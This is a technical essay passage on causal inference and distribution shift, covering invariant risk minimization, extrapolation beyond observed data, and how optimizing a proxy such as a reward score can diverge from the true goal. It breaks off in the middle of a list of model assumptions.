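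If each test wrongly discards a subset at most 5% of the time, there is at least a 95% chance that every reported variable is a true cause. The full set of direct causes survives its test at least 95% of the time, and whenever it does, it contains all the reported variables. But the method can miss causes. With only one environment, it reports none, because even the empty subset passes when there is nothing to compare.

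The number of environments needed to find every cause depends on how they differ. For linear systems with bell-shaped noise, Peters and colleagues prove that intervening on each candidate variable separately is enough. For some causal structures, a single intervention on the right variable is enough. But they also give an example in which three environments are not enough. Let Y = A + B + noise and B = −A + u, where A and u vary in the same way around an average of zero. The first environment has no intervention, A is fixed at zero in the second, and B is fixed at zero in the third. Y varies in the same way in all three, so the empty subset survives and the method reports no causes. The interventions failed because each one fixed a variable at its usual average.

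### Learning features that stay reliable

Invariant causal prediction needs a list of candidate causes, which a photograph doesn't provide, because a cow can appear in any part of the picture. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) therefore tried to learn the right features as well. In their example, a program learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. The program can score well by checking the background, but it will then fail on a cow at the beach. If 80% of the cows stand on grass in one country's photographs and 90% in another's, the difference is a sign that grass is unreliable, and mixing the two collections would hide it.

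A small numerical example shows the same thing. Let X₁ be a cause of Y, and X₂ an effect of Y:

Y = X₁ + noise and X₂ = Y + other noise

X₁ and the noise in Y each have a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while the noise in X₂ always has a variance of 1. The table gives the best weights for predicting Y.

| Features used | Best weights, variance 10 | Best weights, variance 20 |
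|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ only | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Ordinary training, which minimizes the average error over all the data, relies heavily on X₂ because X₂ is very informative. If someone sets X₂ to a million, a predictor with a weight of 0.909 on X₂ will be wrong by about 909,000. Only the predictor that uses X₁ alone has the same best weight in both environments, and changing X₂ does not affect it.

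Invariant risk minimization looks for such a predictor in three steps:

1. Divide the predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the raw input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction.
2. Allow only those pairs for which w is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every training environment separately.
3. Among the allowed pairs, choose the one with the lowest total training error.

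The method minimizes the sum of Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over the training environments, where Rᵉ is the average error in environment e. The same w must also minimize Rᵉ(w∘Φ) in each training environment separately.

This is hard to compute, since checking each condition is an optimization problem of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the conditions with a penalty. They first considered the distance between w and each environment's best classifier, but this penalty jumps abruptly at the very solution they wanted. The slope of the error as w changes gives a smoother penalty. Doubling w and halving Φ leaves every prediction the same, so they also fixed w at 1. The practical version minimizes

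Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

where λ sets the importance of the penalty. In effect, the method checks whether scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would reduce the error in any environment, and penalizes Φ if it would.

*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) reports a test on images of handwritten digits. The program had to classify each digit as below 5 or not, but the experimenters made 25% of the labels wrong and coloured the digits red or green. The colour matched the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% in the test environment. Ordinary training achieved 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test. The paper's new method achieved 70.8% and 66.9%, not far below the 75% that a program would get by identifying every digit correctly.

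That is a large improvement, but Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the experimenters chose the method's settings partly by its accuracy in the test environment. Someone preparing for an unknown environment could not do that.

### Needing 1,001 environments

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski analysed the method in a simple model. Each example has a label y, which is 1 or −1, and two groups of features that depend on the label. The values in each group form a bell-shaped cloud around one point when y is 1 and around the opposite point when y is −1. The cloud's centre and spread are the same in every environment for the invariant features, but vary for the environmental features, where they are written μₑ and σₑ. The learner sees only a mixture of the two groups,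 along with each example's label and environment. It has unlimited data from each environment, so a shortage of examples can't explain any failure.

If the mixture and the learned features are both linear, the method recovers the best invariant predictor only when there are more training environments than environmental dimensions. With 1,000 environmental dimensions, it needs at least 1,001 training environments.

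A learner can combine the 1,000 environmental features into a weighted sum. This sum passes the method's test if the best way to use it is the same in every environment, which requires its average for y = 1 to be proportional to σₑ². Each environment therefore adds one equation that the 1,000 weights must satisfy. With 1,000 environments, there are as many equations as weights, and a solution exists if the centres are linearly independent. One more environment adds an equation that this solution will almost certainly violate.

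With fewer environments, a predictor can use more of the unreliable information. The number of environmental dimensions it can still use is 1,001 minus the number of environments, which is 991 for ten environments and 501 for 500. A predictor that uses these dimensions has a lower training error than the best invariant one, because it has the same invariant features plus some extra information, so the method selects it instead. If exam scores depended on 1,000 features of a school's local setting in this way, checking the scores in forty schools would leave most of that dependence undetected.

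Arjovsky and colleagues had already proved that the method succeeds in a similar linear setting if it has enough environments. With 1,000 environmental and ten invariant dimensions, their theorem requires about 1,100 environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues lowered that number and showed that, in their model, the method fails with any fewer.

### A predictor that is reliable only near its training data

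In the linear case, every new environment removes some of the wrong answers. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that this reasoning breaks down if the mixture and the learned features can be nonlinear. They construct a predictor that looks almost ideal in training:

1. Draw a ball around the centre of each cloud of environmental features in the training data.
2. For any example inside a ball, ignore the environmental features and give the same answer as the best invariant predictor.
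3. For any example outside the balls, use all the features and give the same answer as an ordinarily trained predictor.

This works because in many dimensions, nearly all points drawn from a normal distribution lie at about the same distance from its centre. With 1,000 dimensions and a standard deviation of 1 in each, that distance is about 32. Balls with a radius of 39 then miss fewer than 3 training examples in 100 trillion. The method's penalty shrinks with the square of that fraction, so it is nearly the same for this predictor as for the ideal one.

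Suppose there are ten training environments and the centre of a new environment is about 134 units from each of theirs. By the theorem's bound, at least 99.95% of the new examples lie outside the balls, where the predictor behaves as if nobody had tried to make it invariant. If the environmental features there point strongly enough to the wrong label, the predictor gets more than 97% of the answers wrong. The predictor resembles the rigged law of free fall, which is correct at the tested heights and wrong elsewhere.

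The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues note that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which allows the representation to memorize them. Still, the method was meant to exclude predictors that fail in very different environments, and no realistic amount of extra data from the same environments would exclude this one. Training environments that covered the whole space of possibilities would exclude it, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expect ordinary training to work just as well in that case.

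### Two bits, and two versions of the method

Kamath and colleagues reduce the coloured digits to an example with two bits of input. The label Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The first bit, X₁, represents the digit and has the opposite sign to Y with probability α, which is the same in every environment. The second bit, X₂, represents the colour and has the opposite sign to Y with probability β, which varies between environments.

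For the ideal version of the method, which allows any classifier w, two environments with different values of β are enough to identify every invariant predictor, so 1,001 are not needed. The only invariant predictors are one that depends on X₁ alone and one that always predicts zero.

The practical version can fail on the same problem. Kamath and colleagues set α to 0.1 and trained on environments with β at 0.2 and 0.25. The ideal method predicts 0.8 or −0.8, depending only on X₁. The practical method predicts about 0.96 when both bits are 1 but only 0.29 when X₁ is 1 and X₂ is −1, so it still uses the unreliable bit, X₂. The table shows the average errors, measured as half the squared difference from Y.

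| Environment | Ordinary training | Ideal method | Practical method | Always predicting zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, β = 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Training, β = 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Test, β = 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

The practical method does worse in the test than ordinary training, which makes no attempt at invariance. More environments need not help, and some algebra shows why. Let a be the prediction when both bits are 1, and b the prediction when X₁ is 1 and X₂ is −1, with the signs reversed for the opposite inputs. The penalty in an environment is zero when

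0.9a² + 0.1b² − 0.9a + 0.1b = β × [0.8(a² − b²) − (a − b)]

If this equation holds for two different values of β, the bracket and the left-hand side must both be zero. The equation then holds for every β, so adding more environments rules out no further solutions. The unwanted solution, with a ≈ 0.956 and b ≈ 0.294, meets both conditions.

The practical method then chooses among the remaining solutions by their training error. It picks the right one only if the average β across the training environments is between about 0.29 and 0.71. Someone could add any number of environments with β below 0.28 and get the same wrong predictor.

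This failure is milder than the one with the balls, because all the trained predictors in the table give the same yes-or-no answers and differ only in their confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured digits, the practical method did about as well as ordinary training with these probabilities and much better with the original ones. So the method sometimes works, but passing its test in many environments doesn't guarantee that it has worked.

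Even the ideal method can choose the wrong predictor. Kamath and colleagues describe a family of environments with two invariant predictors. The first always has an error of 0.47, and the second has an error of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies by environment between −1/6 and 1/3. If θ is negative in all the training environments, the second predictor has the lower error in all of them, but its error can approach 0.50 in other environments.

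### The assumptions that do the work

Two environments were enough for the ideal method because a single number describes each environment in the two-bit family, and all the probabilities change in proportion to it. Kamath and colleagues found that a weaker requirement, that environments vary continuously, isn't enough. In one of their examples, a number between 0 and 1 describes each environment, and a learner who has seen every environment below 1/4 still can't tell which predictors are invariant in the rest.

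When the sets of inputs and labels are finite, it is enough for the probabilities to be analytic functions of that number. An analytic function's values over any small interval determine its values everywhere. Under this assumption, almost any two environments reveal all the predictors that are invariant in the ideal method's sense. But data from the environments below 1/4 can't show that the family is analytic, so people have to justify that assumption in some other way.

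In the thesis, Arjovsky calls invariance across all environments "a priori unverifiable" without assumptions, because nobody has access to all of them. Arjovsky also proves that such invariance would limit the average error in every environment. Suppose a predictor's average training error is at most 0.02 for every value of its features, no single error can exceed 1, and the relation between features and target differs by at most 0.01 between any two environments. The average error in any environment is then at most 0.03. The 0.02 can come from training data, but the 0.01 has to hold in environments that nobody has seen.

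Arjovsky's argument for generalizing from the training environments to all others requires that an invariant relation exists and that the training environments are varied enough to reveal it. The first requirement is partly a matter of definition, because the causal version of the theory includes in "all environments" only those in which the target's average response to its direct causes stays the same. That definition does not settle whether nitrogen still raises yield at doses that no environment contained.

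*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares how much data ordinary training and invariant risk minimization need. If the relation between the full input and the target is the same everywhere, and only the mix of inputs changes, both reach the right predictor with similar amounts of data. But if the input includes effects of the target, or features that share a hidden cause with it, ordinary training stays biased even with infinite data. Invariant risk minimization can still get close to the right predictor if the underlying relations are linear or polynomial. The paper's experiments with coloured digits fit this pattern. In the version with a hidden common cause, ordinary training had an error rate of about 70% and the invariant method about 45%, which is only slightly better than guessing.

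The comparison also shows that more examples can't replace more environments. For a polynomial of degree p in n input dimensions, the guarantee requires a number of environments proportional to nᵖ. With ten dimensions, a cubic relation therefore requires about 100 times as many environments as a linear one. Ahuja and colleagues assume a polynomial of known degree, which rules out a predictor that switches its behaviour at the edge of a ball. This assumption is why they get a positive result where Rosenfeld and colleagues get a negative one.

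### Getting more out of the same environments

Later methods try to get more from the existing environments. In *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) identify another weakness of the practical penalty by proving that if a predictor's total training error is at most δ, its penalty in each environment is at most a constant times δ. A large neural network that fits its training data almost perfectly therefore has almost no penalty, even if it relies on photo backgrounds. The danger is greatest when the training environments are alike, because the same unreliable features then work in all of them.

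Yoshida and Slavakis address this by imagining environments more extreme than the real ones. They compute a modified penalty for each training environment and combine the results with weights that add up to 1 but can be negative. With two environments and a minimum weight of −1, the combined penalty is twice the larger penalty minus the smaller, so it heavily penalizes any difference between the two. They report that this outperformed earlier variants of the method on synthetic data and four image datasets.

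These gains suggest that the new penalty helps training find better predictors in practice. But the imagined environments only reweight examples from the real ones. The predictor built from balls gives the ideal answer on all but a minute fraction of those examples, so reweighting them a little barely helps distinguish it from the ideal predictor. Rosenfeld and colleagues had already extended their results to several alternatives to invariant risk minimization, including the earlier method that inspired this one. Excluding their predictor would require either data from outside the balls or a reason to believe the true relation doesn't change there.

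## Interventions beyond the observed range

Even if an agronomist has found the right cause and measured its effect without error at every dose in some range, the shape of the relation beyond that range is still unknown.

Let x be the dose of nitrogen, on a scale where the tested doses run from 0 to 1, and let the outcome be a field's profit. Two relations fit the data perfectly:

- f(x) = x at every dose.
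- g(x) = x for doses up to 1, and 2 − x for doses above 1.

Both f and g are continuous, and in both the dose causes the profit. At x = 10, f gives a profit of 10 and g gives a loss of 8. If someone uses f as a proxy and g is the truth, the discrepancy ξ is zero throughout the tested range and 18 at x = 10. Randomized experiments with x between 0 and 1 can't distinguish f from g, because they would have the same results under both.

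A support-extending intervention sets a variable to a value outside its support. Setting x to 10 is an example, but setting x to 0.5 is not, even if it is the first intervention on the dose and all earlier data come from watching what farmers do.

### When the data determine the best predictor

In *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021) worked out when existing data determine the best way to predict an outcome under new interventions. In their model,

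Y = f(X) + noise

where f is the causal function. A hidden variable may influence both X and the noise, which is called confounding. For example, if farmers give more nitrogen to fields with better soil, part of the high yield at high doses comes from the soil.

One way to judge a predictor is by its worst-case error, which is its largest average squared error across all the interventions under consideration. Many models of the world could have produced the same data. The data determine the best predictor if, for any margin, however small, there is a single function whose worst-case error is within that margin of the lowest possible in every one of those models.

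The type of intervention matters too. Choosing each field's dose by lottery removes the confounding, because the dose no longer depends on the soil. Adding 20 kilograms to whatever each farmer would have used preserves the confounding. The main results cover sets of interventions in which at least one removes the confounding or all of them preserve it. If at least one removes it, no predictor has a better worst case than f. Some such restriction is necessary because, if an intervention ties the dose to the hidden variable in a new way, the data may not determine the best predictor, even when f is a straight line.

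Christiansen and colleagues then assume that the data determine f at every value in the support. This assumption is enough for interventions that stay inside the support, no matter how curved f is.

Support-extending interventions require a further assumption about the class of functions that may contain f. Any two functions in the class that agree on the support must agree everywhere. Straight lines, cubic polynomials, and smooth curves that continue in a straight line beyond the support all meet this condition. The condition fails for any class that contains both f(x) = x and the bent function g. If it holds, the data determine the best predictor at any distance from the support.

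Christiansen and colleagues also built a practical method, called NILE, which fits a flexible curve inside an interval and continues it in a straight line from each end. They think this might be reasonable when nobody has more specific knowledge. But the farm adviser also continued a straight line beyond the data, and it predicted 41 tonnes of wheat from 1,440 kilograms of nitrogen.

Even when the fitted function belongs to the right class, small errors in the data can lead to large errors outside the observed range. If the true relation is a cubic and the estimate of the x³ coefficient is off by 0.01, the resulting error is at most 0.01 between x = 0 and x = 1, but it reaches 10 at x = 10.

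### If any continuous function is possible

Without a restriction on the class of functions, the guarantee disappears. Christiansen and colleagues prove that if f can be any continuous function, then for every predictor, and for every amount of error, some model fits the same data but makes the predictor worse than the best possible one by at least that amount. Their proof constructs the model:

1. Find a region outside the support where some intervention puts x.
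2. Keep the true function unchanged on the support.
3. Inside the region, make the true function equal to the predictor plus a large constant.
4. Join the pieces with a continuous curve.

Adding a constant to the function only in a region without data leaves the observed data unchanged. If the intervention always lands in that region and removes the confounding, a constant of 10 adds 100 to the average squared error, and a constant of 1,000 adds a million.

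The theorem applies to every predictor, including one that an ideal method learned from unlimited data. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) proves a similar result, that when a policy never takes a certain action in some situations, more samples from that policy don't reveal the action's effect there. Researchers need either a structural assumption that links the missing cases to the observed ones, or new interventions that try the action. *Symmetries and Causality* (2026) likewise concludes that there is "no general strategy to deal with lack of observational support."

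The theorem does not imply that wild functions are likely, and people often have good reasons to expect a relation to continue smoothly for some distance. But they can easily rely on that expectation without noticing, because most fitted models return a number at x = 10 whether or not anyone has considered whether the relation holds there.

That number depends heavily on the type of model. In *Engression*, Shen and Meinshausen (2023) fitted three common types to data from a cubic curve, with inputs between −2 and 2. Beyond that range, the linear model continued in a straight line and the tree-based model stayed flat. The neural network had fitted the training data almost perfectly, but its predictions outside the range were arbitrary.

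### Limiting how steep the relation can be

Suppose we don't know the relation's formula, only that its slope never exceeds some number K in magnitude. Many functions then fit the data, but the bound on the slope limits how far apart they can be outside the support. Let δ be the distance from the support to the farthest value that an intervention produces. Two functions that agree at the edge of the support can each change by at most Kδ over that distance, so they end up at most 2Kδ apart, even if one rises and the other falls.

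Suppose every intervention removes the confounding. Then the worst-case squared error of a predictor that is correct on the support and obeys the slope limit is at most 4δ²K² above the best possible. The table gives this bound for K = 2.

| Distance beyond the support, δ | Largest gap between two functions, 2Kδ | Bound on the excess squared error, 4δ²K² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 4 | 16 |
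| 10 | 40 | 1,600 |

If only some of the interventions remove the confounding, the bound has an additional term, 4δK times the standard deviation of the noise. If that standard deviation is 1, the extra term raises the bound at δ = 0.1 from 0.16 to 0.96. Christiansen and colleagues conclude that a slope limit is useful only for interventions close to the support.

The functions f and g show that the gap can get this large. Neither has a slope steeper than 1, and x = 10 is 9 units beyond the support, so they can differ there by at most 2 × 1 × 9 = 18, and they differ by exactly that much. (The theorem covers smooth functions, so g's corner would need slight rounding.) A more cautious predictor could keep predicting the last observed value. Its error would be at most Kδ, which cuts the bound on squared error to a quarter, but 400 is still a large squared error at δ = 10.

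Someone still has to choose K. In *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) take the limits on the slope from the data by assuming that the slope outside the support is no more extreme than the slopes inside it. For f(x) = x, the slope is 1 at every tested dose, so the upper and lower bounds at x = 10 are both 10. The assumption rules out g, although g fits the data as well as f does.

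Pfister and Bühlmann's approach can limit the curvature instead of the slope, and this choice can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the outcome between 0 and 1 is x − x²/4, so that its slope falls steadily from 1 to 0.5. If the slope stays within this range beyond the data, the outcome at x = 10 is between 5.25 and 9.75. If the curvature stays the same instead, the slope keeps falling and becomes negative after x = 2, and the outcome at x = 10 is −15. Both assumptions are consistent with all the data between 0 and 1.

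Data can show that some assumptions are too strict. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (2026) deals with predicting a treatment's effect at a new site from experiments at a few others. If the new site's characteristics are not a suitable linear combination of the tested sites' characteristics, the experiments alone provide only a range of possible effects. Stricter assumptions narrow this range, but if they are too strict, they contradict the experimental results. Similarly, an observed slope of 3 refutes the assumption that the slope never exceeds K = 2. But if the slope stays below 2 in the data and reaches 50 somewhere beyond, the data won't show that K = 2 is wrong.

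### Moving a variable upstream of the cause

Several newer methods can predict the effects of untested interventions even when the relation between cause and outcome is curved. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because most of these methods predict the effects of changing a variable upstream of the cause, and they assume that the cause itself has already taken the relevant values.

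Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023) study such a case in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*. An action A affects a cause Z, which affects an outcome Y. For example, A could be the setting of an irrigation valve, Z the moisture in the soil, and Y the growth of a crop. In one dimension, their model is

Z = mA + V and Y = ℓ(Z) + noise

where m is a constant, V stands for other influences on moisture, such as rain, and ℓ can be curved. Two assumptions do most of the work. The effect of A on Z is linear, so researchers can calculate where an untested valve setting would put Z. And V can take any value, so Z has already been everywhere, and enough data would reveal the whole of ℓ. Only A leaves its observed range.

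The method can recover Z without observing it directly, up to a linear change of scale and a shift, from measurements that depend on it. In simulations, Saengkyongam and colleagues trained it on actions between −1 and 1 and tested it on actions between −3 and −1. Its errors were much smaller than those of an ordinary neural network and about as small as those of a version given the true Z.

The assumption about A's effect on Z is essential. Christiansen and colleagues had already proved that if this effect can be any continuous function and there is hidden confounding, the data don't determine the best predictor for untested actions. This is true even if the relation between the cause and the outcome is linear.

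The assumption that V can take any value helps much less in practice than in theory. Suppose m is 1 and V is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. An action of 3 puts Z at around 3, a value that about 2% of the observations made at A = 1 already reach. An action of 10 puts Z at around 10, but fewer than one in a quadrillion of those observations would reach even 9. A dataset of 10,000 observations would have no data on ℓ near Z = 10, although the theory counts those values as part of the support.

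Shen and Meinshausen's own method, engression, uses noise in a similar way. Their model is Y = g(X + noise), which adds the noise to X before applying the curve g. Suppose a farmer never sets a fertilizer spreader above 150 kilograms per hectare, but it sometimes delivers 170. The harvest then contains information about the effect of 170 kilograms, even though no recorded setting was that high. Errors in weighing the grain would not help, because they enter after the crop has responded. The guarantee also requires g to be strictly increasing or strictly decreasing, which rules out a crop that benefits from some fertilizer but dies from too much.

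von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues (2025) apply related ideas to cells in *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption*. Biologists can switch genes on or off, singly or in combination, but there are too many combinations to test. The paper assumes that each change shifts a hidden state of the cell by a fixed amount, and that the shifts add up. It also assumes that the hidden state has a normal distribution, which gives every value some probability. If the tested changes are varied enough, the data then determine the effect of any linear combination of them.

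The guarantee covers linear combinations of tested interventions, which include a hundred times a tested drug dose as well as new pairs of genes. It extends to the larger dose because the theory assumes that shifts add up, which implies that a hundredfold dose moves the hidden state exactly a hundred times as far. In the theory, the hidden state already covers every value, so only the label of the intervention is new.

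In one simulation, three training interventions moved a two-dimensional hidden state by (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the state had a standard deviation of 0.25 in each direction. Combining the first two interventions gives the same shift as the third, and the method predicted the result accurately. Combining the first and third gives (2, 1), which is four standard deviations from the centre of the nearest training data. The method located the hidden state correctly, but its predicted measurements did not fully match the true ones because it had too little data on how such states appear in measurements.

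von Kügelgen and colleagues also tested the method on about 88,600 leukemia cells. In predicting the effects of activating two genes together, it did better than earlier deep-learning methods and about as well as a simple linear version of itself. These tests concern new combinations rather than stronger doses. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) also deals with combinations. The training data there vary one variable at a time, and the test data vary several together, so each variable stays within its own observed range.

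*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, June 2026) brings several of these results into one framework. In these models, an attribute, such as an intervention's label, sets the probabilities of hidden concepts, which produce the observed features. The framework assumes that every attribute allows the same concept values. Its main extrapolation theorem also assumes that the log probability ratios between attributes depend linearly on a known description of the attributes.

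The data then determine the result for any new attribute whose description is a weighted sum of the observed descriptions, with weights that add up to 1. The weights can be negative, so the new attribute can lie far outside the observed range. For example, if the observed attributes are 0 and 1, the data also determine the result for 10, because 10 = 10 × 1 − 9 × 0. By the same reasoning, if 20 switches affect the concepts only singly and in pairs, the results for the 211 settings with at most two switches on determine the results for all 1,048,576 settings.

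Yi and colleagues point out that without an assumption linking the new attributes to the observed ones, an unseen attribute could have any effect and the observed data would be the same. They also note that the framework doesn't cover interventions that fix a concept at a definite value or change which values are possible. It therefore covers a new valve setting that makes high moisture more likely, but not an intervention that sets the moisture itself to a level it has never had.

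### Taking the cause itself past its record

In *Extreme Treatment Effect*, Bodik (2024) addresses the harder case, in which the treatment itself goes beyond its observed range. For example, a study may include doses of a medicine only up to 20 milligrams, while a doctor wants to know what 25 would do. Bodik acknowledges that there are no data on the answer and that any method must rely on "strong unverifiable assumptions."

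The method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes how the largest values in a sample are distributed. This helps Bodik adjust for differences between the patients who receive the largest doses and everyone else. But the distribution of doses does not determine how patients respond to them, so Bodik must also assume that the response near the top of the observed range continues beyond it.

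Bodik applies the method to a Swiss river, the Reuss. On 6 June 2002, a weather station near Zurich recorded 111 millimetres of rain, and the river nearly breached its banks. Bodik asks how the river would have responded to 120 millimetres. The ground absorbs much of a light or moderate rainfall, but a larger share of the water from a severe storm runs into the river, so a curve fitted mostly to ordinary days could underestimate the flood. Concentrating on the heaviest observed rainfalls avoids that mistake, provided nothing else changes between 111 and 120 millimetres.

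The mathematical model allows doses of any size, including several kilograms of a drug. Bodik claims only that the model works in a "reasonable neighborhood" of the observed values, where people can expect the effect to continue. The river question goes about 8% beyond the record, and the medical one 25%. The size of the neighborhood depends on the drug, and the data may not show where it ends.

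## How a strong optimizer chooses where to push

People who test a proxy usually make moderate changes to ordinary cases and hold other conditions as steady as they can. An optimizer makes larger changes, moves toward whatever scores highest on the proxy, and may alter the conditions those testers held steady. Bodik's question about a storm slightly heavier than the record involves only a larger change, because storms are not chosen for their scores.

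### How far selection reaches

A simple way to optimize a proxy is best-of-n selection, which generates n candidates, scores each with the proxy, and keeps the highest-scoring one. Increasing n increases the optimization pressure, which is how strongly a process selects or produces states with high proxy values.

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 100 candidates lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, according to the exact values in Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. For larger samples, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, where n is the number of candidates. For a million candidates, this gives about 4.9 standard deviations.

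If proxy scores are normally distributed, the best of 100 random candidates lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million lies about 4.9 above it. Searching 10,000 times as many candidates therefore less than doubles the distance from the mean. But about one candidate in 160 scores above 2.5 standard deviations, and only about one in 2 million scores above 4.9. Someone who had checked the proxy on 100 random candidates would almost certainly have seen nothing like the best of a million.

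Standard deviations describe how far the score moves, but an optimizer can change much else about the outputs. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution of outputs before and after optimization. If p(y) is the starting probability of output y, and q(y) is its probability afterwards, then

D(q‖p) = Σ q(y) × log(q(y)/p(y))

This divergence is the average logarithm of the factor by which each output's probability has changed, weighted by how often the output now occurs. Its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. If a process keeps drawing until it gets an output in the top 1%, each of those outputs becomes 100 times as likely as before, so the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats. The blog post *Measuring Optimization Power* similarly measures optimization by the share of possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved.

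For best-of-n selection, the usual formula for the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. It can be derived by giving each output a rank u between 0 and 1 according to its proxy score. A single random draw is equally likely to have any rank, while the rank of the best of n draws has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is therefore the average of log n + (n − 1) × log u over the best of n draws, for which log u averages −1/n. The formula gives 3.6 nats for n = 100 and 12.8 for n = 1,000,000.

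Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper limit. Suppose the outputs are heads and tails, equally likely, and the proxy prefers heads. Selection can at most return heads every time, which doubles the probability of heads, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is nearly exact when each output is so rare that the same one seldom appears twice among the n candidates, which is often true of long texts.

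### Picking a high value and making one

The blog post *Selection vs Control* argues that people use "optimizer" for two kinds of process, selection and control. The difference affects how far an optimizer can go outside the tested range. Best-of-n selection can return only what the starting process already produces. Beirami and colleagues' formula for the probability of each output implies that selection can make an output at most n times as likely. An output that occurs once in a billion draws therefore has less than one chance in 1,000 of being the best of a million.

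A process that produces high values can go beyond any value seen before. A program that controls a fertilizer spreader can set it to 1,440 kilograms even if no farmer has ever used more than 150. The original distribution gives that dose zero probability, so the KL divergence of the new distribution from the original is infinite, as it would also be for a dose of 151 kilograms. KL divergence is therefore useful for measuring changes within the support of the original distribution, but not for comparing how far interventions go beyond it.

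Training an AI model falls somewhere in between, because it changes the probabilities of outputs directly instead of filtering finished outputs. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) reports that training could typically move a model 10 nats from its starting point before the true objective began to fall, and estimates that best-of-n selection would need about 60,000 candidates to move it as far. It also warns that "not all nats are equal", since two methods can move a model equally far with different results.

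### A rare output with the highest score

An optimizer's choices depend on where the proxy's errors are. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. The proxy score is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature that the human judges happened to reward.

| Output | Starting probability | True quality | Proxy score |
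|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy ranks the two common outputs correctly, and its overall correlation with quality is about 0.88. But it gives the highest score to C, the worst output. A tester who examined ten random outputs would have an 82% chance of never seeing C.

Gans considers training that rewards high scores and penalizes KL divergence from the starting model. Each output's probability is then proportional to its starting probability times e^(M/λ), where M is the proxy score and λ is the penalty's weight. As λ approaches zero, the model produces C almost every time, and average quality falls from 0.743 to 0.4.

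Best-of-n selection leads to the same place, but quality improves at first:

| Candidates, n | Chance of selecting C | Average proxy score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 20 | 33% | 0.627 | 0.734 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.637 | 0.466 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

A little selection mostly replaces B with A, which improves quality. Stronger selection replaces A with C, and the proxy score keeps rising while quality falls. People who tried n = 4 and saw the improvement might well conclude that n = 100 would be better still.

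The result in this example depends on C's narrow lead over A. If A's score were 0.65 instead of 0.62, C would no longer have the highest score, and strong selection would return A almost every time, with a quality of 0.9. The correlation between score and quality would hardly change. So a proxy with many errors can still be safe to maximize if none of them gives a bad output the highest score, but a single error that does so can make an otherwise good proxy unsafe.

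### When the boundary decides

C scores highly because of an irrelevant feature, but limits on what is possible can also make a proxy diverge from its goal. *Goodhart Taxonomy* describes a proxy and a goal that are correlated and have a joint normal distribution. Only points inside a large circle around the centre (a ball in more dimensions) can occur.

Suppose the correlation is 0.5, each variable has a standard deviation of 1, and the circle has a radius of 4. The proxy reaches its maximum of 4 at the circle's edge, where the goal is 0. The table shows what happens as the proxy rises to that maximum.

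| Proxy value | Average goal value | Highest possible goal value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 3.46 |
| 3 | 1.34 | 2.65 |
| 3.5 | 1.17 | 1.94 |
| 3.9 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

At moderate proxy values, the correlation matters most, so a higher proxy usually comes with a higher goal. Near the edge, the circle allows a very high proxy value only if the goal is close to zero. Without the circle, the average goal would be 2 at a proxy value of 4 and would keep rising as the proxy increased.

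Only about one draw in a million has a proxy value above 3.9, so these points barely affect the correlation. Ordinary data would fit the normal distribution with or without the circle. Finding the boundary would take either a very large sample or some knowledge of what limits the two variables, such as a fixed budget they share.

### Paying for the proxy with what it leaves out

Limited resources play a similar part in a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A list of attributes describes the state of the world, and the proxy includes only some of them. The model makes these assumptions:

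- People want more of every attribute.
- All the attributes compete for limited resources, so lowering one always makes room to raise another.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The proxy rises with every attribute that it includes.
- The optimizer keeps going until the proxy is as high as possible, or raises it without limit if there is no maximum.

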